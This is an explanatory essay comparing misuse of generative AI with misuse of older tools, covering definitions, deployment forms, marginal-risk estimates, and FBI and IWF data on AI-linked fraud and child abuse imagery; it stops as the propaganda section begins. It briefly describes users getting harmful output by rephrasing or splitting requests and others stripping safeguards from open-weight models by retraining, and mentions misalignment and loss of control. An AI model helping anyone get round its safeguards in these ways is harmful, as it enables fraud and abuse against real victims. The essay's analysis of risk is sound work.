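# Misuse of generative AI compared with misuse of earlier technologies, and whether democratic control of deployment can reduce it

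## What misuse and deployment mean

People misuse generative AI when they try to cause harm with AI systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. Criminals use these systems to write scam messages, blackmail people and make sexual images of people without their consent. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states also use them in cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the frauds and fake images well documented, but it found little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

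All of these harms predate AI. People had long sent fraudulent letters, doctored photographs and broken into computers. How much does generative AI add to the harm people already do with older tools? And can public control over who deploys the most capable models, and to whom, reduce it?

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", a phrase they take from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. This definition requires intent. In an example from Google DeepMind's researchers, an AI agent that runs a power grid does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a power cut. That is an accident. If the grid's operators had skipped tests that would have revealed the problem, it would be negligence, which Anderljung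 and Hazell also exclude, calling it incompetent use. It would be misuse only if someone had used the agent to cause the power cut deliberately.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Unlike misuse, this does not require anyone to intend harm. A related worry is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that solving misalignment would not also solve misuse, because a system that faithfully serves people's goals can serve bad ones. They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

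The power grid example comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper defines misuse more narrowly, as a user instructing a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. This definition suits a company designing defences against its customers, but it is too narrow for deciding who should control deployment. It excludes a developer that turns its own model to harmful ends, and a government that does the same with the developer's approval. Anderljung and Hazell's wording covers both.

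They admit that their wording poses a problem. People disagree about what is harmful, so misuse is "an undeniably contentious and political concept". They therefore stay with cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. Three cases show how well this approach works.

A scam email is a clear case of misuse, since the sender means to cheat the recipient and hardly anyone would defend it. But Anderljung and Hazell point out that a message written to trick a particular person can read much like an ordinary marketing email, so a company whose model drafts it has to guess its purpose from the text.

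State surveillance is harder to classify. Anderljung and Hazell count as misuse the Chinese government's use of face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing in the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which a UN report said might amount to crimes against humanity. A government that runs such a programme will presumably call it public security, and its own law may well permit it. The Xinjiang systems are mostly older kinds of AI, but the same dispute arises over generative systems that can read and summarise people's messages. When Anderljung and Hazell describe the US export controls on AI chips, they rightly refer to what the US government "considers" Chinese misuses, since somebody has to decide what counts as harm and the states that might decide are also possible misusers.

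The third case is a security researcher who uses AI to build a tool for breaking into computers. Companies pay for such work, known as penetration testing, in which authorised experts attack a system so that its owner can repair the weaknesses they find. This is not misuse when the owner has given permission and the aim is repair, but it is misuse when a thief runs the same tool on the same network. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a person who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a network, which both attackers and defenders have reason to ask.

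The definition works well enough in a courtroom, where the facts about a person's aims have come out, but it helps a company much less when it must answer a request within seconds.

### Generative AI, frontier models and dual use

Generative AI learns patterns from existing material and produces new material that follows them. Its developers feed an enormous amount of text, images or other data through a program and adjust its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its output is good. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Further training makes the model more useful and teaches it to decline harmful requests.

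Most people use a system, meaning a model with other software around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing. A system can also include filters that block harmful requests and answers. The difference matters for misuse because some safeguards are in the model's weights and others are in the surrounding software, so a person who obtains only the weights gets none of the software safeguards.

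A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, calls the term a moving benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, likewise set no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and they add that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best models that anyone can download, so a rule that covers today's leaders but not the developers trailing them would control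 access to frontier capabilities for only months.

Dual use describes a technology whose useful and harmful applications rest on the same capability. Software security is a clear example. In *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic attributes the cybersecurity strength of its model Claude Mythos Preview to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. Whoever learns of a flaw can repair it or exploit it. Some software is not dual use. Anderljung and Hazell mention DeepNude, a program that removes the clothes from people in photographs, as something society would be better off without.

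Shah and colleagues would like to delete dangerous capabilities from frontier models outright, but report that researchers have not found a reliable way to do it, and that deletion might damage too many useful applications. The remaining option is to control who may use these capabilities and under what conditions, which is a matter of deployment.

### Four forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI companies' use of their own systems, found that "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of the cases it examined. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the work of the researcher Irene Solaiman, who describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, where each step towards openness gives up some control. This section uses four points on that gradient, ordered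 from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Form | Who can use the model | Who can watch its use | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and software | The developer alone | The developer |
| Restricted access | Users whom the developer has vetted | The developer, if it keeps records | The developer, for one user or for all |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up | The developer, less well where another business stands in between | The developer, for one user or for all |
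| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody, beyond each operator's own copy | Nobody |

Internal use begins when a model does real work inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet in operation. Internal use is the easiest form of deployment to reverse, because the company can switch the model off whenever it likes, but internal models often run with fewer safeguards. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model write code in their own systems or start training other models. An employee with the right permissions could use such a system to cause harm. Outsiders would be slow to find out, because internal use is also the hardest form for the public to see. There are no customers to complain and no independent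 researchers to run tests, and regulators cannot establish for themselves which systems exist.

Restricted access opens a model to a chosen group. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks than other customers face. An earlier version of the rules, in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, required members to let the company retain their data. Without such records, a developer could check users' identities at the start but not see what they did afterwards. People admitted to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* must also still follow the company's usage policies.

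A public service runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. Users reach it through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, and they never hold the model's weights. Toby Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, whether it is public or restricted. It lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use, revoke access and repair a weakness for every user at once. But Bengio and colleagues note that users still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Revoking access also doesn't undo past use, so a fraudster who loses an account keeps every message the model has already written.

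Releasing a model with open weights ends the developer's control over it, because anyone can download, run and alter the published parameters. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe such releases as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models itself, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, which gives this admission some credibility. After release, they write, the developer cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Malicious users can remove the safeguards by training the model further, and a single altered copy can then spread to many others.

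The computing power and expertise needed to run and modify the largest open models limit who can misuse them, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Websites that host models can also take down a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues say this deters many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies people already have.

There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of smaller languages can adapt the model to their language when its maker would not have. But publishing the weights doesn't let outsiders see how other people use the model.

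A model can also reach the fourth row of the table without anyone deciding to publish its weights. If thieves copied the weights of a closed model, its developer would be in the same position as if it had published them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Developer, deployer and user

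Besides the victim, misuse of a model can involve up to three parties. The developer builds the model. The deployer, such as a shop that runs a customer service chatbot on another company's model, puts it into a product. The user types the request. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models through ChatGPT.

A shop may know its customers' names and addresses, but the developer, not the shop, has the weights and may never learn who those customers are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models because it has a less direct view of the user, the setting and the purpose when customers come through another company's platform.

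Users, deployers and developers can all commit misuse. A user can write a scam, a deployer can sell a product made for scammers, and a developer can use a model against its own customers or the public. If a model's weights are open, anyone can deploy it without a contract with the developer or even contacting it. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies such a model for harmful purposes.

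### Why the size of the risk does not settle who should control it

Generative AI could add a great deal of harm, and control over frontier models would still achieve little if most of that harm came from open weights that people had already downloaded, or from older, weaker models that are good enough for writing scam emails. In a field where generative AI adds only a little harm, control might still be worth having if misuse could, in rare cases, cause a catastrophe.

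Nearly every restriction that stops harmful use also stops some useful work, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Society can also step in later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, as they describe in their Misuse Chain. Measuring the added harm does not show which of these steps would work best.

Defining misuse and deployment does not settle who should control deployment. A company may sensibly restrict a dangerous model without consulting anyone, and an elected government may control deployment and still misuse the technology.

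On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and the company had given access to more than 200 companies and governments that it chose.

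## How to measure what AI adds to the risk of misuse

Counting every fraud in which a criminal used AI would overstate the harm AI has added, because some of those criminals would have cheated the same people with emails they wrote themselves. The useful number is the difference between the harm people are expected to do with a model and the harm they would do with the tools already available. Researchers call this difference marginal risk and the harm done with existing tools the baseline.

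Marginal risk is easy to confuse with uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's success at a task. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare the results. The trial measures how much a model helps people who are already trying, but it doesn't measure how many people will try or how much damage they will do if they succeed.

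### Expected harm in two invented examples

The usual formula has three parts:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Marginal risk is the expected harm with AI minus the baseline. The numbers below are invented, and cover one year.

| Invented example | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud without AI | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 million |
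| Fraud with AI | 3,000,000 | 0.6% | $2,000 | $36 million |
| Rare attack without AI | 10 | 0.01% | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Rare attack with AI | 20 | 0.03% | $100 billion | $600 million |

The marginal risk is $26 million for the fraud and $500 million for the rare attack. Most of the extra fraud comes from the larger number of messages. Expected harm would have risen to $12 million if AI had only made the messages more convincing, and to $30 million if it had only made them cheaper to send in bulk.

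People can check the fraud estimate against records. It implies 5,000 successful frauds a year without AI and 18,000 with it, enough to leave traces in bank data, police reports and surveys of victims. The records are incomplete. The FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat those losses as a lower bound far below the true worldwide figure. A rise in fraud could also have causes other than AI. But if surveys found 6,000 successful frauds where the estimate implied 18,000, the estimate would be wrong.

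Nobody can check the figures for the rare attack this way. These invented figures imply one success in 1,000 years without AI and one in about 170 years with it. The chance of seeing no successful attack in a given decade is then 99% without AI and 94% with it, so we would learn almost nothing about which figure is right from ten years without one. Anterola and colleagues face this problem with biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill, so experts can refine their guesses but can't test them.

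Analysts estimate the chance that such an attack succeeds by dividing it into stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. Suppose the rare attack has four stages and attackers have a 10% chance of getting through each. Their overall chance is then 0.01%, as in the table. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 30%, the overall chance rises to 0.03%. Even if the model made success at that stage certain, the overall chance would be only 0.1%, because nearly all attackers would still fail at one of the other three stages.

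This is somewhat reassuring when a model supplies information but the attacker also needs materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on it for long, because laboratory automation is lowering the practical barriers too. Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage, and a single low estimate for that stage would then understate their chances.

The formula also counts a small chance of disaster as equal to a steady loss of the same average size. In the invented example, the rare attack costs an average of $600 million a year, but it costs nothing in nearly every year and at least $100 billion in the others. A government could reasonably pay more to avoid the risk of such an attack than to avoid $600 million a year of ordinary fraud, which victims and banks can absorb.

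### The six-step framework of 2024

Much of the debate about marginal risk goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much models with open weights add to misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They proposed that anyone who claims such a risk should work through six steps:

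1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws against sharing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and an email filter may catch a scam whether a person or a machine wrote it.
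5. Consider how easily society could strengthen its defences, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

They then took one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it covered. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. Hazell's 2023 study examined how language models could produce personalised scam emails, but not whether the emails would get past the protections in modern email services. A study of propaganda showed that models made text cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of spreading it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely to be the larger expense. Another, on pandemic pathogens, did not compare a model's answers with what people could already find online.

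Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the six studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. When they applied the framework themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of specific people on ordinary laptops and phones.

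Several authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and had an interest in setting a high bar for claims of harm. Their framework still produced a damning result for sexual images, which counts in its favour.

These findings are out of date because they describe the models and studies of February 2024. The low rating for software flaws also assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Anterola and colleagues report later models' results in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished. Five months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts with the same computing budget. Both models are closed, but Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the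 leading ones, so the 2024 rating is not a reliable description of today's open models.

The complaint about missing comparisons has held up better. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with a baseline. They added that even a good comparison at release can't show how much harm an open model will do, because people can retrain it afterwards.

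### From test scores to dollars

The checklist by Kapoor and colleagues can show that an argument is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how large a risk is. Anterola and colleagues try to calculate the size because AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and define them differently. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm and OpenAI's to what a model can do, while Anthropic put off setting one and then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. Expressing thresholds as expected harm would let outsiders compare them.

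*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method for measuring how much AI adds to the risk of misuse. Analysts first write scenarios that specify an attacker, a target and a means of attack. They estimate the harm in each scenario without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. Next they choose tests that indicate whether a model has the relevant skill, and estimate how a given score would change the number of attempts or the chance of success. Finally they add up the results.

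*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine scenarios, from ordinary phishing to state espionage. It defines marginal risk as the difference between a world with no significant use of AI and one where every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. That comparison is useful for estimating how bad misuse could get, but it would probably overstate the harm in the first months after a release, when many criminals have not yet changed how they work.

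Anterola and colleagues take as their baseline an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten kinds of attack, including ransomware against large organisations, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. For this kind, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, offered as a public service, would add 10% more attempts. They assume these attempts would succeed six times out of ten, as the model did in the simulated network. The 5,000 extra attempts would then succeed 3,000 times and add $12 billion of harm.

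The added harm across all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust that figure for different forms of deployment by assuming how much of the harm would occur under each, relative to a public service.

| Form of deployment | Assumed exposure (public service = 1) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
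| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Restricted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The yardstick for the estimate is $1 billion, the amount of damage that helps define a catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. To keep the estimated damage for a year below that amount, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's. The comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate is the total for a year of mostly small incidents.

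The table's apparently strong case for restricted access depends on exposure figures that Anterola and colleagues assumed, and which they call "uncited author priors". They assume, for example, that vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled attackers. The low figure for restricted access follows from that assumption, so it can't be evidence that vetting works. They accept this and present the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would have to find out, among other things, how often impostors pass identity checks and how often thieves take over approved accounts.

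The total of $67.9 billion is also uncertain. About $50 billion of it comes from low-skilled, high-volume crime such as phishing, and would be counted even if the model had scored zero in the simulated network. More skilled attacks account for most of the rest. The estimate gives them a success rate of 60%, but a second calculation, which multiplies the success rates of the stages, gives 8.4%. The paper does not resolve this sevenfold difference. The estimate also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If AI defences prevented three quarters of the added low-skilled crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

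However, the calculation underestimates the added harm in one respect, because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts and so assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If all 55,000 ransomware attempts succeeded 60% of the time, that row alone would add $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The estimates still support a rough conclusion about public release. Even with the lowest baseline in the interval, a public service at this level of capability adds $13.6 billion a year, well over the yardstick. The paper's proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, however. It would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is reliably above zero, with the computing budget and test conditions fixed in advance. An outside tester can check whether a model has crossed this threshold. The paper proposes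 no working threshold for biological weapons, because the tests and expert estimates it would need do not exist yet.

### What belongs in the baseline

If a developer compares each new model only with the best models already available, the comparison leaves out the risk those earlier models added. Five releases in a row could each add 20% to the risk without any one looking alarming, yet the risk after the fifth would be about 2.5 times what it was at the start (1.2 to the fifth power).

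*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and notes that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledged the problem in a 2025 report, calling it "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, points out more bluntly that a company can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies which each add 1% a month together add about 10%. After a commenter challenged a related calculation, the post's author conceded that risks from different developers overlap, so adding them up can overstate the total.

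Competition makes the baseline change faster. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time allowed each company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Both policies set conditions, such as acknowledging the change publicly. The argument for relaxing safeguards is that strict ones achieve little when a criminal can use the rival's model instead.

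Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the criminal knows about the other model, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using the two together. They doubt all three conditions, with good reason. For example, a criminal may well try the most famous chatbot instead of searching for the most permissive one. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

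Subtraction is still worth using despite these problems. If the developer in the example had kept the baseline fixed, its fifth report would have shown a rise of about 150%. But the Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. And if a dangerous capability is already in a model that anyone can download, a company deciding about its next release needs to know how much that release would add to the risk that already exists.

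It makes sense to report the added risk against two baselines. A comparison with today's tools helps with a decision about one model, and a comparison with a fixed date, such as 2023, shows how much risk has built up. Reporting the accumulated risk doesn't limit it, though, because each developer controls only its own releases, and a single careless release of open weights raises the baseline for everyone. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise is especially plausible without a regulator or other body that monitors the total.

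### When there is no evidence of harm

A lack of evidence for marginal risk can mean that the risk is low, that nobody has looked properly, or that the harm is too rare to have shown up yet. This is a problem for the argument, made by opponents of new AI rules, that governments should wait until somebody has established the marginal risk.

Which of these is most likely depends on the kind of misuse. If AI had tripled the number of attempted frauds, banks and their customers would notice, so several years of good data without a rise would be real evidence that AI had added little. A decade without a rare kind of attack is weak evidence, because it is almost as likely with AI as without it. Small experiments that find no significant effect also can't rule out a modest one. For example, Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, which found no statistically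 significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without the language models of the time.

A defender of marginal risk can answer that the concept doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Analysts can test the stages of an attack separately, run uplift trials and ask experts for a range instead of a single figure. Companies can also act before they are sure. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, but it treated the model as though it could. Companies can also add a safety margin for errors in the estimate, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they often don't.

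This answer works for dangers that somebody has thought of, but Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework can't account for others. The answer also leaves open who should carry the burden of proof. A government could let companies release a model until someone shows that it is dangerous, or it could require them to show first that the model is safe enough. When there is little evidence, the outcome depends on which rule the government chooses, and measurement can't determine which rule is right.

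### Benefits

Marginal risk measures only harm. A model that adds $26 million of fraud might also help thousands of small businesses with their accounts, but the formula leaves out that benefit. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk or count what society loses when a developer holds a model back.

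Some benefits do belong in the calculation. If banks used the same model to stop a third of the successful frauds in the invented example, expected harm with AI would fall from $36 million to $24 million, and the marginal risk would fall from $26 million to $14 million. Estimates that leave out such defensive uses, like the one by Anterola and colleagues, are too high as measures of net harm.

Most benefits are of another kind, such as faster drug research or cheaper software, and often go to different people from those who suffer the harm. Weighing the benefits against the harm therefore requires a judgement about how much each person's gains and losses should count. Even on the harm side, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Marginal risk estimates only one side of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, but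 a decision that ignored that side would be worse. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the companies that now make these decisions, writes that settling the acceptable trade-off "requires inclusive public discourse".

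## Fraud, sexual images and propaganda: what AI has added

Most of the AI misuse that reached the news between January 2023 and March 2024 was simple. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a classification of misuse that Marchal, Xu and other Google researchers built from nearly 200 media reports from that period. Some people attacked the AI systems themselves, for example by getting round a model's safeguards, but far more used the capabilities the systems offered, often through consumer products and without advanced technical skill. Impersonation was the most frequent tactic, at over 20%.

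The sample shows what people did with AI, but not how much AI added. Marchal and Xu acknowledge that journalists may favour sensational cases, and the researchers did not directly compare AI misuse with older methods such as ordinary image editing. Their anecdotal evidence suggested that older methods were still more common. Better figures now exist for fraud, abuse imagery and propaganda, although none measures marginal risk directly.

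### Fraud and impersonation

Reported losses to internet crime were rising fast before generative AI could have contributed much. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which is based on complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, shows that losses grew about two and a half times in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Over the next three years, as chatbots became common, annual losses doubled to $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints in 2025.

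This is weak evidence that AI hasn't transformed fraud. People moved much of their lives online during the pandemic, which gave criminals more targets, and the growth might have slowed far more without AI.

AI has clearly changed the work that goes into a scam. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest reported losses of any kind of scam in 2025, at $7.2 billion. A scammer befriends a victim by text message or on a dating app, leads them to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits, and vanishes with the money when the victim tries to withdraw it. Organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. A language model can take over much of the chatting. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to produce thousands of different conversations quickly.

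Criminals also use AI to make videos of celebrities endorsing fake investment clubs, to write emails that sound like a company's chief executive, and to clone the voice of a grandchild who supposedly needs money at once. People have manipulated video and audio for decades, as the FBI points out, but doing it well now takes much less skill and money. Marchal and Xu describe a case from February 2024 in which an international company reportedly lost about $26 million. An employee transferred the money after an online meeting in which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was a computer-generated impostor.

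The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI for 2025, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of total losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses in 2025 | Losses recorded as AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
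| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. The AI-related losses in that row cover a whole year of complaints, yet they are only slightly larger than the loss from the one fake meeting in 2024. Either such cases are very rare, or companies seldom find out what fooled them or tell the FBI.

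Someone who gets a fluent message from a fake bank can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million in AI-linked investment fraud and more than $8 billion in all investment fraud as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That's plausible, but there would be the same gap if most scammers still worked without AI.

The $893 million is therefore probably too low as a count of fraud in which criminals used AI. As a measure of what AI added, it could also be too high, since some of those victims would have lost their money anyway. There is also no trend to examine, because the FBI's year-by-year tables for people aged 60 and over mark AI as a category that it did not capture in 2023 or 2024. Still, even if all $893 million had been new losses in 2025, it would account for only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase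 in losses.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses and causes large losses with or without AI. Within investment fraud, the average AI-related loss was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 overall. In romance scams, it was about $30,000, compared with $40,000 overall. People aged 60 and over bore 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI doesn't seem to have changed the victims' ages much.

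The best hint of a change in volume is the rise in complaints about phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and spoofing (faking the sender's identity). People aged 60 and over filed 2,856 such complaints in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Machine-written messages, which take little effort to produce, could explain this rise, but so could a change in how the centre sorts its complaints. A seventeenfold increase in two years is steep enough to suggest that the sorting may have changed.

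### Sexual images and child abuse imagery

Kapoor and colleagues had already judged the added risk from fake sexual images considerable in 2024, because open models had made Photoshop skills unnecessary.

The most careful counts are of child sexual abuse material, and come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts look for this material online and check it against the legal definition. The IWF dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery in 2025 (Irish Examiner, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*). Realistic AI-generated material appeared in 491 reports that year, up from 193 in 2024 (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). AI therefore still accounts for a small share of the abuse imagery that the foundation knows about, appearing in fewer than one report in 600.

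One report can cover many files, so the Internet Watch Foundation also counts images and videos. It found 8,029 realistic AI-generated ones in 2025, up 14%, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos grew much faster. *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The foundation described this as a 26,362% rise, though the percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was tiny.

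If the total rose by only 14% while videos went from 13 to 3,440, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation then assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025. Offenders may have switched to video in 2025 and then gone back to making both, or analysts may have come across a few large collections in one year and not in another. These counts show that the material exists in quantity, but a single year's rise or fall is weak evidence of how much people are making.

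The case for a change in kind rests more on what the videos contain. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in category A, the most severe class of abuse imagery in British law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). An offender can use a model to produce a video of almost anything, without the access to a child that filming requires.

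Synthetic videos of child sexual abuse can have real victims. The Internet Watch Foundation found that the videos often showed recognisable real children. They can depict children who have never been abused, as well as children whose abuse ended years ago. Photo editing could already do some of this for a single picture, but it could not produce thousands of realistic videos.

Children are also reporting fakes of themselves to Report Remove, a British service that helps them stop intimate images from spreading online. In the first six months of 2026, it received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, the figures include other forms of image editing, so they don't show that AI produced every picture. An advantage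 of these figures over the analysts' counts is that each report comes from a child who knows about the image and wants it removed.

All these counts depend on somebody finding the material and recognising it as AI-generated. Analysts used to spot AI images partly by their overly polished look, but the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that this no longer worked in 2025. Some of what the foundation counts as photographs may therefore be synthetic, and the error will grow as models improve. The counts also miss material that someone generates at home with an open model and never shares. But analysts who search harder will find more, even if offenders make no more than before. The foundation also campaigns for binding AI laws, which gives it a reason to emphasise increases, though this is no reason to doubt that the videos exist.

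The foundation's figures also exclude adults, so the evidence that this misuse has grown is much stronger for children than for adults.

### Propaganda and political advertising

Governments ran covert propaganda campaigns, often called influence operations, long before language models. They paid people to write posts under false names, created websites that looked independent and planted stories with journalists. Language models make the writing and translating cheaper, but they help much less with finding readers.

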